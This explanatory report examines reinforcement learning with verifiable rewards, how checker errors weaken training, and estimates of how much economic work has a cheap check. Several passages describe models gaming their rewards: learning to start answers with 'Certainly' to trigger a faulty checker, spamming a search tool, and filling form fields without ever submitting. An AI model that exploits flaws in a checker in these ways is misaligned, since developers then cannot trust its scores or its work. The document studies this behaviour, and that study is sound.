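The evidence for rubric training is strongest where the judge can see most of what matters, as in a short story. It is much weaker for work like the café memo, where a serious error can go unnoticed unless someone repeats the calculation. A judge with a calculator or the right design software could catch some of these errors, but it would still need a reason to use those tools and a criterion for each thing worth checking.

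### Why a rubric score is not a certificate

Unlike a certificate, a rubric score gives the café owner only the grader's verdict. If she doubts the 70 marks, she has to check the memo herself or ask someone else to grade it. Even a perfect score from a careful judge wouldn't show that the wiring could power the machine.

A good record doesn't guarantee that a judge is sound either. The Center for AI Safety's judge did well on work from earlier models but then accepted far too much work from newer ones.

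The consultant could still supply a certificate for part of the memo. If he listed every payment, the owner could check the totals in a spreadsheet and count the rows to find that 12 months of the lease were missing. The spreadsheet couldn't show that the machine will sell for $2,000 in five years, or that the café will still be open.

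## Why AI training concentrates where checks are cheap

Training a model to write better café memos requires grading every memo it attempts, and a training run can involve millions of attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the grading, for example by comparing an answer with a key or running a test suite.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to calculate the five-year cost of leasing an espresso machine, and the answer key lists $11,400. The model answers eight times, with some randomness so that its answers differ. A program gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the key and 0 to the rest. Two match, so the average reward is 0.25.

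An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training software then makes the words in the right answers more likely and the words in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages, so nobody has to show the model how to do the calculation.

The standard formula, given in Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step made some forecasting models overconfident. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released language model, leaves it out because the division gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

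If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success fails all eight times in 92 per cent of groups, so even an easy check is of little use for training until the model can sometimes pass it. Developers therefore look for tasks of moderate difficulty. Olmo 3's developers removed tasks from the smaller model's training set if it solved them in more than five of eight attempts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training a model to write olympiad proofs using only problems that an earlier version solved in one to three of four attempts.

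### Counting the checks

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains. One training run had 500 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 256 tasks, so the run used 2,048,000 answers, all of which had to be checked. The total number of checks was probably nearer three million, because the software generated about 50% more answers than it used and discarded groups in which every answer received the same reward.

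Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11 minutes to check each project. At that speed, two million checks would take 375,000 hours, or about 188 years of full-time work, and would cost $19 million at $50 an hour. The expert comparisons in GDPval took more than an hour each, so two million of them would take over a thousand years of full-time work.

Checking also has to keep up with training. A typical training step for Olmo 3 took about 1,000 seconds. If people spent 11 minutes marking each of the 4,096 answers in a Mellum2 step, about 2,700 of them would have to work at once to finish in that time.

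An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to imitate human judgement so that people don't have to judge every answer. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So the check must be automatic, but it doesn't have to be exact. The model in training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so developers usually penalise it for straying too far from its starting point.

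JetBrains says it chose reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for Mellum2 because a program can check every task unambiguously, whereas errors in a learned reward model might overwhelm the training signal. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Mellum2's checking system also uses a language model to judge free-form answers.

### What an imperfect check does

Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *a* the chance that the check accepts a wrong attempt, and *b* the chance that it rejects a right one. A right attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong one with probability *a*. The expected reward is therefore

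*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Subtracting this from 1 − *b* gives a right attempt's expected advantage, (1 − *a* − *b*)(1 − *p*), and subtracting it from *a* gives a wrong attempt's, −(1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. With a perfect check these would be 1 − *p* and −*p*, so the check's errors shrink both to 1 − *a* − *b* times that size.

In the lease example *p* is 0.25. If the check accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, the factor is 0.7, and the expected advantages fall from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.525 and −0.175. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. If the two error rates, *a* and *b*, add up to 1, the check carries no information, and if they exceed 1 in total, training makes the model worse.

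This derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the program also accepts any answer beginning with "Certainly", and that one of the six wrong answers begins that way. Then *a* is 1/6 and *b* is 0, so the factor is high, at 5/6. But the three answers that pass each get an advantage of 0.625, so training makes the word "Certainly" more likely along with the correct arithmetic. The word is much easier to learn than the arithmetic. Once every answer begins with it, every answer passes, *a* is 1, and learning stops at whatever accuracy the model has reached.

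Experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi support this. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and the model still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. In another, researchers planted faults in the checker that a model could trigger. When the word "Certainly" triggered the fault, accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, and when "python" did, it fell to 0.6 per cent. With a sound checker, accuracy was 85.6 per cent. The model didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

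Random errors can still do damage. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of the rewards. The formula gives a factor of 0.4 for that error rate, which should only have slowed learning. Slower learning also produces a worse model if the developer can't afford to train for longer.

### How checks fail in different fields

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". They accept 86 to 93 per cent of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions, where there are more ways to phrase an answer. Language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, and some have accepted an answer that consisted of a single colon.

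Where the survey gives both error rates, the formula turns them into a rough measure of how much signal is left.

| Check | Wrong accepted (*a*) | Right rejected (*b*) | 1 − *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, comparison with a key | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Medicine, weak judge with a rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
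| Science, weak judge with a rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The rows come from several studies with different test data, and the rubric figures measure agreement with a panel of stronger models, which may also be wrong. The factor also does not show which kind of error is more dangerous. The judge and the reward model in mathematics have similar factors, but the judge's errors are mostly false acceptances, which a model can learn to trigger.

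The rates can also change during training. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Test suites also tend to accept incorrect code, but the effect depends on whether the model learns to exploit this. In one study, 15 per cent of a model's programs passed a standard set of tests but failed a stricter one, though only about half of those were actually incorrect. Training on the weaker tests inflated the rewards but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

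Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, rates fields by the gap between what the check measures and what the developer wants. The gap is low for mathematics, low to medium for code, medium for answering questions by searching, and high for search habits and web forms. A program can easily confirm that a form field is filled in, but a model rewarded for each field may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Similarly, Verma's search agent, rewarded for the overlap between its answer and the right one, began to spam its search tool. The ratings are one practitioner's judgement from runs on a few processors, not measurements.

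### What developers train on

Few companies publish which tasks they train their leading models on, so the best evidence comes from openly described training sets. The table breaks down the tasks in three of them by share. The first two belong to Olmo 3 and the version of Mellum2 that reasons at length before answering. The third is a five-field mix from *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026).

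| Type of task | Olmo 3 | Mellum2 | Five-field mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29% | 28% | 25% |
| Code | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Following instructions | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| Using software tools | – | 12% | 12% |
| Science and general knowledge | – | 4% | 22% |
| Logic puzzles and similar | – | 13% | – |
| General conversation | 20% | – | – |
| Number of tasks | 104,869 | 259,000 | 87,699 |

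In AI training, "following instructions" mostly means obeying rules that a program can test, such as a word limit or a required file format. A program can confirm that a letter has three paragraphs, but not that the letter would persuade anyone.

Of the three, only Olmo 3 has a separate share for conversation tasks, which a language model grades. But two of the three sources of those tasks include reference answers that the grader can compare responses with. The remaining source, ordinary conversations with chatbots, supplies about 7 per cent of all the tasks.

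Other developers report similar choices. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a first phase of reinforcement learning on about 200,000 tasks in science, mathematics, code and tool use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a model from the chip company Nvidia, lists 21 training environments, each a set of tasks with the software that runs and checks them. The environments cover the same fields, plus long documents and safety.

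These mixes are not independent evidence, because developers borrow from one another. JetBrains took much of its mathematics from the Olmo 3 release and many of its other tasks from Nvidia. The shares also count tasks, not computing time. Developers choose tasks partly for their effect on the model, not only for how little effort they take to check. Multiple-choice questions take about as little effort to check as anything, but JetBrains cut their number because too many of them made the model worse at following instructions. The Olmo 3 developers gave slightly more weight to mathematics and instructions because training on those had worked best in trials.

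Still, Wei's law would predict this pattern, and the calculation for two million checks explains most of it. Legal advice, management and design hardly appear in any of the three training mixes.

### Building new checks

Developers can extend training to new work by building environments for it. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a language model write the environments. For each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" or "time scheduling", the model wrote eight puzzle generators in Python, each with a verifier. One generator fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the smallest total. The verifier calculates that total exactly and compares it with the answer, so nobody needs to write an answer key for each grid.

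The 418 environments left after filtering produced about 16,000 puzzles. The variety of environments mattered more than the number of puzzles. Before training, the model scored 65.9 per cent on a reasoning benchmark. With the number of puzzles fixed, it scored 71.2 after training on 25 environments and 75.2 after training on 400. The score didn't rise steadily with the number of environments, since training on 100 gave only 69.9.

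Such a pipeline can reproduce the concentration it is meant to reduce. He et al. removed topics unsuited to rule-based checking before building any environments, so the 418 environments vary widely as puzzles but are all easy to check.

Office work is harder to set up. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, trains a model to operate ordinary desktop programs. Each task needs an instruction, a computer with the right files and applications, and a verifier that inspects the state of the computer afterwards. Creating these by hand is laborious because all three must be consistent. Tencent automates the work and requires the verifier to reject the starting state and accept a finished example.

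Checking that a verifier rejects the starting state and accepts the example isn't enough, because the example and the verifier may share a mistake. If the instruction is to save the March accounts as a PDF, a verifier that only looks for a new PDF would pass both checks, but it would also accept the April accounts. Tencent therefore tests each verifier for false acceptance, using a plausible wrong result, and for false rejection, using a right result reached in a different way. Tasks that fail go back for repair.

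The trained model completed 41.0 per cent of 100 long office tasks, up from 23.3 per cent for the model Tencent started with. Tencent had also trained it on recorded examples of successful work, so the gain can't all be attributed to the verifiers.

Even in this project, Tencent found that automated production favours tasks that are easy to make: short jobs in a single application are common, while long jobs that move information between several applications are rare. To counter this, Tencent counts which skills its tasks cover and generates more tasks where there are gaps.

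Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes a finance environment in which a model searches company filings and submits an answer supported by sources. This format works well for a question about last year's revenue, but not for an opinion on whether the shares are overpriced.

### When an environment pays for itself

On cost alone, an environment is worth building when *F* < *n* × *s*, where *F* is the fixed cost of building it, *n* is the number of attempts it will check, and *s* is the saving per attempt compared with the next best check.

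As an invented example, suppose a specialist needs 40 hours at $100 an hour to build an environment for bookkeeping tasks, so *F* is $4,000. An automatic check costs one cent, while a bookkeeper would need three minutes at $40 an hour to check the same attempt, which costs $2. Each automatic check saves $1.99, so the environment pays for itself after about 2,010 attempts. That is about 126 tasks with 16 attempts each, or less than half the attempts in one Mellum2 training step.

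If a language model can judge the same work for five cents, the environment saves only four cents per attempt and takes 100,000 attempts to break even. Many developers would just use the judge. The case for the environment then depends on how much harm the judge's extra errors would do, which the rule leaves out.

Automation lowers the fixed cost. If a language model can write and test the environment for $20, the environment breaks even with the five-cent judge after 500 attempts. The puzzle environments supplied about 38 puzzles each, so at 16 attempts per puzzle, each would pass 500 attempts in a single round.

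Sharing environments lowers *F* further. Nvidia has released most of its environments, and for a developer who reuses one, *F* is little more than the cost of installing it. This helps explain why the published mixes are so similar.

This rule leaves some work out of reach. Each merger is so particular that an environment built for it might check only a handful of useful attempts. A tax environment needs rebuilding when the law changes, so its fixed cost recurs. No program can determine whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, so *s* doesn't exist for that task.

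### Does the skill carry over?

Training on easily checked tasks would matter far beyond mathematics and code if the resulting skill carried over to other work. The puzzle experiment gives some evidence that it can. Without any mathematics problems in its training data, the model improved from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent on school word problems and from 9.8 to 14.0 per cent on a competition.

But mathematics is easy to check too, and the model came from the Qwen2.5 family. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a mathematical Qwen2.5 model's score on an older benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included many of the problems, and almost any further training helped bring out what it had memorized. Part of the gain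 from puzzles may also come from memorization.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports transfer in the other direction. The model was already strong in mathematics, code and natural science, so Nvidia applied reinforcement learning to subjects such as humanities and sociology. Performance improved significantly in every field. This suggests that training can improve general habits of reasoning as well as performance in particular subjects, but it doesn't show how the model would do on work with no right answer.

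Mellum2 is a better test because its training mix had no separate share for open-ended conversation or safety. JetBrains published scores for both versions of the model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Similar tasks in training? | Brief version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | 29.9 → 41.7 | 20.0 → 58.4 |
| Using tools over several turns | Yes | 43.1 → 66.3 | 60.5 → 69.4 |
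| Competitive programming | Yes | 30.9 → 37.2 | 75.1 → 69.9 |
| Wins against another model on developers' requests | No | 66.7 → 68.1 | 64.4 → 69.5 |
| General conversation benchmark | No | 62.9 → 62.2 | 63.4 → 66.9 |
| Noticing false premises | No | 24.0 → 18.0 | 14.0 → 15.0 |
| Harmful responses (lower is better) | No | 8.4 → 23.1 | 12.2 → 20.6 |

The reasoning version became somewhat better at general requests, as it would if skills transferred, while the brief version hardly changed. Neither became clearly better at noticing false premises, and both gave many more harmful responses. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and a language model scored the tests of developers' requests, false premises and harmful responses. Programming performance fell even though programming was in the training mix, so training on a skill doesn't always improve it.

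The decline in safety isn't inevitable. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning mix had no separate share for safety either, but its smaller model's safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell why their safety results differed, though Olmo 3's mix did include graded conversation.

There are also reasons to expect limits. In Verma's runs, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do sometimes. If that holds generally, practice on proofs can't give a model an ability to negotiate that it lacked. Verma doesn't claim that it holds for much longer training on more varied tasks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents trained on one type of environment tend to fit its rewards too closely. This agrees with the puzzle result that variety helps. The research agents that did all the engineering for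 two papers but misjudged their own evidence are another sign that a model can be good at one skill without being good at a related one.

Training with a bad check can damage a model's unrelated abilities. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a small model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent after training on mathematics with faulty rewards.

Skill seems to carry over fairly well between fields with checks, but only partly to conversation. The evidence is weakest for work that is hard to check, because measuring improvement requires a reliable check, which that work lacks.

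### If it carries over, and if it doesn't

Suppose a law firm has a model draft 100 contracts, and 30 contain a serious mistake. A partner who reviews them finds 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 6 bad contracts reach clients. A later model makes a serious mistake in only 10, but these are subtler and the partner finds 30 per cent of them, so 7 bad contracts reach clients. The clients are slightly worse off even though the model is much better at law. Capability could improve faster than checking in this way if skill learned on easily checked tasks carries over well to other work, and the firm might gain more from better review than from a better model.

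If skill doesn't carry over, the later model still makes mistakes in 30 contracts, however good it is at mathematics. The partner can see this and go on reviewing as before. The danger then is that a firm without such a partner will hear how good the model is at mathematics and assume its contracts are just as good.

Developers can also build training environments for the parts of a contract that a program can check, such as whether every defined term has a definition and every cross-reference points to the right clause. A model trained in these environments would produce tidy contracts. How good the terms were for the client would depend on how much the training also improved the model's choice of terms, and tidy drafting would make bad terms harder to spot.

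## How much of the economy's work has a cheap check

Most jobs, like the contract, have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. Researchers estimating how much of the economy's work is checkable therefore start with tasks rather than whole jobs. They list the tasks, grade the check available for each, decide which grades count as cheap, and add up the tasks that qualify. American studies usually take the list from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

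### How the weights change the answer

Adding up the tasks requires a weight for each one. Suppose an accountant at a small firm has three tasks, and only the first is easy to check, because its payments must add up to the bank's total. Each task could be weighted by its market rate, which is what the firm would pay a specialist to do that task alone.

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year | Market rate per hour | Cost a year |
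|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching payments to invoices | 250 | 4 | 1,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| Writing the monthly report | 12 | 50 | 600 | $50 | $30,000 |
| Advising on major purchases | 4 | 100 | 400 | $150 | $60,000 |

Matching payments is one of the worker's three tasks, so by count 33 per cent of the job has a cheap check. It also makes up 94 per cent of the times she starts a task, 50 per cent of her hours and 25 per cent of the cost. A developer deciding how many checks to build might care about the count, while an employer planning staff needs the hours. Of these measures, cost best reflects the economic value of the work.

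In practice nobody observes the market rate for each task, because the accountant gets one salary for all her work. Researchers usually spread that salary evenly over her hours, which would put the checkable share of her pay at 50 per cent instead of 25. With this method, wages affect the result only through differences in pay between jobs.

Data on hours are also hard to find. O*NET's surveys ask workers how important a task is and how often they do it, but not how long it takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) convert the frequency answers into yearly counts, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 2,080 for tasks done hourly or more often. They then assume that every task in a job takes equally long. By this method, the accountant would spend more than 90 per cent of her time matching payments. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too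 little weight to rare tasks that take a long time.

They found that tasks that software built on language models could speed up account for about 42 per cent of employment but 52 per cent of the wage bill, so the choice of weights matters for real jobs. These figures measure how much work AI could help with, not how much can be checked.

### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the closest thing to an economy-wide survey of checks. It estimates how easily a developer could train an AI on each kind of work by reinforcement learning (RL), using scores that language models gave to 17,951 O*NET tasks from 894 occupations.

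An annotator first decides whether a task needs a physical body. If it does, the task fails the index's "physical feasibility gate" and scores zero. In the revised version of the index, 43.9 per cent of tasks fail. The annotator scores every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and has to write a justification before each score.

| Dimension | Scores 1 if | Scores 10 if |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the work, and they disagree | A program can give a definite verdict |
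| Simulation | Practice needs live markets or people with something at stake | The setting is digital and cheap to copy |
| Information | The key facts are tacit or physical | All the facts are in digital form |
| Variety | Every case is different | Every case has the same structure |
| Decisions | The work takes dozens, each depending on earlier ones | One step completes the work |
| Feedback | It is rare, late and general | It comes at once, for every step |
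| Tools | The work needs complicated software with no way to automate it | The work is text or code, or a program can do it directly |
| Output | There is nothing to inspect | There is a complete product to inspect |

If *S* is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is 100(*S* − 1)/9, so all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by how important workers say each task is. The weights made almost no difference in the first version of the study, where weighted and unweighted averages had a correlation of 0.999.

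Averaging the dimensions can hide the fact that nobody can check a task. A task that scores 1 on verification and 8 on everything else has an average of 7.125 and an index of 68. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task with a perfect check but no way to practise is no easier to train on than one that can be practised but not checked. That seems a better argument for using the lowest score than for using the average, since either problem can make training impractical. The choice may not matter often, because tasks that score well on verification tend to score well on most of the other dimensions. But one model produces all eight scores in one answer, so some of that pattern may come from an overall impression of the task.

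### Which jobs score highest

In the first version of the index, data entry keyers (71.0), correspondence clerks (68.6) and proofreaders (68.6) scored highest, and the top ten were all clerical or information-handling jobs. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks are still at the top of the revised version. Dishwashers, stonemasons and floor layers scored zero in the first version because all of their tasks failed the gate. Averages for broad groups ranged from 8.2 for construction to 49.2 for office and administrative support.

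Scores in the first version rose from 33.6 for entry-level positions to 36.7 for the middle ranks, then fell to 26.8 for executives. Scores in the revised version also peak in the middle. This makes sense, since junior workers do more physical tasks and executives do more work that only other people can judge.

The pattern for wages is less reliable. In the first version, the index was highest for workers somewhat above the middle of the pay scale. Among jobs of equal seniority in October 2022, one that paid about 2.7 times as much as another scored about 13 points higher on average. In the revised version, the higher-paid job scored 1.5 points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The switch in main annotator from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash may explain most of the shift, although the revision also changed some of the wage calculations.

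Weighting occupations by jobs or pay could change a national figure substantially. In the study's data, the half of occupations that score above the median contain about 79 per cent of positions and, when positions are multiplied by average salaries, about 82 per cent of total pay. The true shares may be lower because the data come from public professional profiles, which manual workers are probably less likely to have. The data also describe whole occupations, and an occupation above the median can still contain many tasks with no cheap check.

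### At least 14 per cent of tasks

The verification scores are the most useful part of the index for estimating how much work can be checked. In the revised version, tasks that pass the gate have an average score of 5.2, with quartiles of 3, 5 and 7.

The tasks that pass the gate have an upper quartile of 7, so at least a quarter of them score 7 or more. Since 56.1 per cent of all tasks pass, at least 14 per cent of all tasks, or about 2,500, score 7 or more. No more than a quarter of the tasks that pass score above 7, so at most 14 per cent of all tasks score 8 or more. The share that scores 9 or 10 could be anywhere from almost zero to 14 per cent.

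This figure can include work that has no certificate, since a score of 7 falls short of the definite verdict that earns a 10. Annotators were also told to count language models used as judges, and to credit methods that researchers could plausibly develop within five years. The café memo might earn a 7 because a model can grade it with a rubric, even though the model could pick the wrong memo.

Even a score of 10 wouldn't guarantee that a check is sound, since casting out nines and a weak test suite both give definite verdicts but accept some wrong answers. The annotators also judged each check from a job title and a short description of the task. They didn't build any of the checks or try to get wrong work past them.

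On the other hand, the index leaves out physical work that is easy to check. A customer can lay a spirit level on a new floor, and a plumber can test a pipe under pressure. These tasks score zero because a developer can't train an AI on them purely in software. Grading and sorting farm produce is an occupation that consists largely of checking, yet it scored zero in the first version. If a third of the tasks that fail the gate had a check worth a 7, they would add nearly 15 percentage points, doubling the 14 per cent.

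The lower bound also depends on the annotator. In the first version, the average verification score was 4.5 and the upper quartile was 6. Only 59.3 per cent of tasks passed the gate, and at most a quarter of those scored above 6, so at most 15 per cent of all tasks scored 7 or more. In the revised version, the minimum share is close to 15 per cent. A newer model may have more information about recent ways of checking work, or it may just score more leniently.

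### Other ways to classify tasks

The most cited measure of AI's effect on jobs comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by a team led from OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains that a task counts as "exposed" if a tool based on a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. We can learn little from this measure about how easily the work can be checked. For example, a model can draft a company's strategy in a minute, but the board may need years to find out whether it was any good.

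The revised RL index has a correlation of 0.91 with exposure across all 894 occupations, mainly because physical jobs score low on both. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38. With human ratings of exposure instead of GPT-4's, it is −0.10, or almost no relationship.

Forty-eight occupations, including microbiologists, have high exposure and a low RL score, while another 48, including railway conductors, have low exposure and a high RL score. The first group pays an average of $122,970, compared with $75,798 for the second, and 44 per cent of its positions are managerial. An estimate of exposure can therefore be a poor guide to checkability in the jobs where wages are highest.

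Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, use a measure closer to the idea of an answer key. They split compound tasks, since one O*NET entry can include both diagnosing a heating system and repairing it. This gave them 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities, which three language models placed on a five-level scale of cognitive difficulty. At the second level, someone could write a complete manual for the work. At the third, the worker must use judgement, and two workers may produce different but equally good results.

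An estimated 40.2 per cent of working time, weighted to represent the US economy, goes to tasks at the third level or below that are purely digital and face no professional or legal barrier. This figure includes judgement tasks, so it can't serve as the checkable share. Counting only the first two levels would come closer, because every competent worker gives the same answer on those tasks and one worker's answer can be checked against another's. That check isn't always cheap, because the work has to be done twice.

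A good check doesn't require similar answers either. Lean can check entirely different proofs of the same theorem, and the same tests can check different programs. Much of this work would rank high on a scale of cognitive difficulty, yet it has some of the best checks available. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga plan a separate study of the consequences of failed work and how they interact with ways of verifying it.

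*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores more than 19,000 tasks on features that might affect how easy they are to automate. One is how much the task relies on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people find hard to put into words. Experts can't write rubric criteria for skill they can't describe. Another is how much human performance varies. Wide variation may show that quality is worth measuring, but it doesn't mean that quality is easy to measure.

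Schaal's index ranks management among the most exposed work, whereas the RL index gives executives low scores. Schaal reports that higher-paid workers have more tacit knowledge, which would suggest that checkable tasks make up a smaller share of wages than of all tasks. But the paper is inconsistent about whether tacit knowledge rises or falls with pay, and it used models to rate a general feature of tasks, not to look for a check.

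### Can language models grade tasks reliably?

All of these estimates rely on language models, because asking experts about 18,000 tasks would be slow and expensive. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this practice in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by giving three leading models the same tasks and the standard exposure rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57 per cent. When they used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment in American counties, one model's scores gave a significant loss of jobs and another's gave a small gain that could have been due to chance.

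In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent depending on the model. She doubts that better methods would settle on one correct figure, because "exposure" has several meanings. An annotator might take it to mean that AI speeds up a few tasks or that it replaces the whole job. "Verification" is also ambiguous, since developers, buyers and cryptographers each use it differently.

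The annotators of the RL index seem to agree much more closely. The revised version compares Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Each pair agrees on the gate for 94 to 95 per cent of tasks. Their task scores correlate at 0.87 to 0.90, and their occupation scores at about 0.97.

Much of that agreement is about which tasks are physical. In the first version, 59.3 per cent of tasks passed the gate, with an average score of 45.5, and the rest scored zero. The gap between these two groups accounts for about 75 per cent of the variance in all task scores, so two annotators who agreed perfectly about the gate but gave unrelated scores to the tasks that passed would still have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlations are higher, so the models must agree on more than the gate. But they are for overall scores, and the study doesn't report agreement on verification alone.

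Two annotators' scores can also be highly correlated and still give different checkable shares. Suppose one annotator gives ten tasks verification scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, so that three reach 7. If a second annotator scores every task one point higher, four reach 7, and if a third scores every task one point lower, only one does. The three sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet the checkable share ranges from 10 to 40 per cent.

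Other studies suggest that this worry is realistic. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine models score jobs with the same rubric, and their scores agreed far more on how jobs ranked than on the level of the scores. The study therefore uses only each job's rank in its analysis. This is sensible for comparing jobs, but an estimate of the share of work that can be checked depends on the level of the scores.

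Even rankings can change when a model is updated. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared the scores that older and newer versions of the same model gave to public-sector roles. The two versions' scores correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, while scores from two current models from different companies correlated at 0.68. The older versions also rated tasks as less exposed. Part of this change is legitimate, because the models were rating what AI can do, and AI had improved.

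Using more models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of a mistake they all share. GPT-4 and human annotators differed widely on medical transcriptionists, rating their exposure at 0.87 and 0.23 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The disagreement doesn't show which rating was right, and averaging GPT-4's rating with those of similar models might not bring it any closer to the human one.

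Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Yin and her colleagues call the approach circular because researchers are using a technology to measure its own reach. The objection is somewhat weaker for verification, since whether a bank reconciliation has a cheap check doesn't depend on what AI can do. But it applies fully when the rubric counts model judges as a check, because the annotator then has to estimate how reliable other models are.

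Comparing the scores with later outcomes would help, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that there isn't yet evidence to compare exposure estimates with. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink made an early attempt with job advertisements. In the first version, occupations one standard deviation higher on the index had 2.9 per cent fewer openings after ChatGPT's release than they otherwise would have had. A result that large could arise by chance about 8 or 9 times in 100. Even a clear result would not test the verification scores on their own, because the index combines them with seven other scores.

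### A figure nobody has measured

No published study gives the share of work, measured by wages, that has a sound check. The 14 per cent figure is a share of tasks, and it includes tasks whose checks can let wrong work through. The earlier estimate, measured by research spending, also relies mostly on unsound checks, and it classifies whole fields instead of individual tasks.

Researchers could estimate the share by grading a random sample of 400 of the 18,000 tasks, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the wages paid for it. If 14 per cent of the sample had a sound check, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. To draw the sample, they would need to know how long workers spend on each task, which would take a new survey or time diaries.

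They would then have to build the checks and try to defeat them. At the $4,000 assumed earlier for a bookkeeping environment, building 400 checks would cost $1.6 million. The cost could be lower, because many tasks, such as advising on a major purchase, have no plausible sound check to build. It could be higher, because failing to fool a check for a week doesn't prove that it is sound. The researchers could establish soundness only where they had a precise specification and a proof.

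## Whether economic value lies in the hard-to-check parts

Any wage-based estimate of the checkable share of work depends on current wages. If AI made checkable work nearly free, those wages would change, and so would the share. One view is that most of the money would then go to work that is hard to check.

The argument for the hard-to-check parts is that developers can most readily train AI on work that is easy to check, and competition then pushes the price of that work down towards the cost of computing. Customers still need someone to decide what to make, judge whether the result is any good and take responsibility if it fails. People who can do that remain scarce, so they can charge more relative to everyone else.

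"Value" here means what people pay, which can differ from how much they benefit. Suppose a software project costs $100,000, of which $60,000 pays for code that tests can check and $40,000 for working out what customers need. If the code becomes free and nothing else changes, all the remaining spending goes on the hard-to-check part, even though the customer's $60,000 saving comes from the checkable part.

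### A model with two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a detailed version of the argument. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by computing power times available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The other cost is

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Suppose a specialist earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 5. Verification costs $20 if mistakes show up within an hour, and $40,000 if they take a working year of 2,000 hours to show up. More experience lowers the cost only if pay rises more slowly than experience. For example, if a specialist with four times the experience earns eight times as much, verification costs twice as much.

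The formula counts the whole delay as a cost, although nobody spends a year looking at one piece of work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert is liable for undiscovered mistakes throughout the delay, which is reasonable for an auditor who signs a company's accounts. But the result depends heavily on what counts as learning the truth. Their example of a short delay is a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, but a program that compiles can still contain a fault that nobody notices for years.

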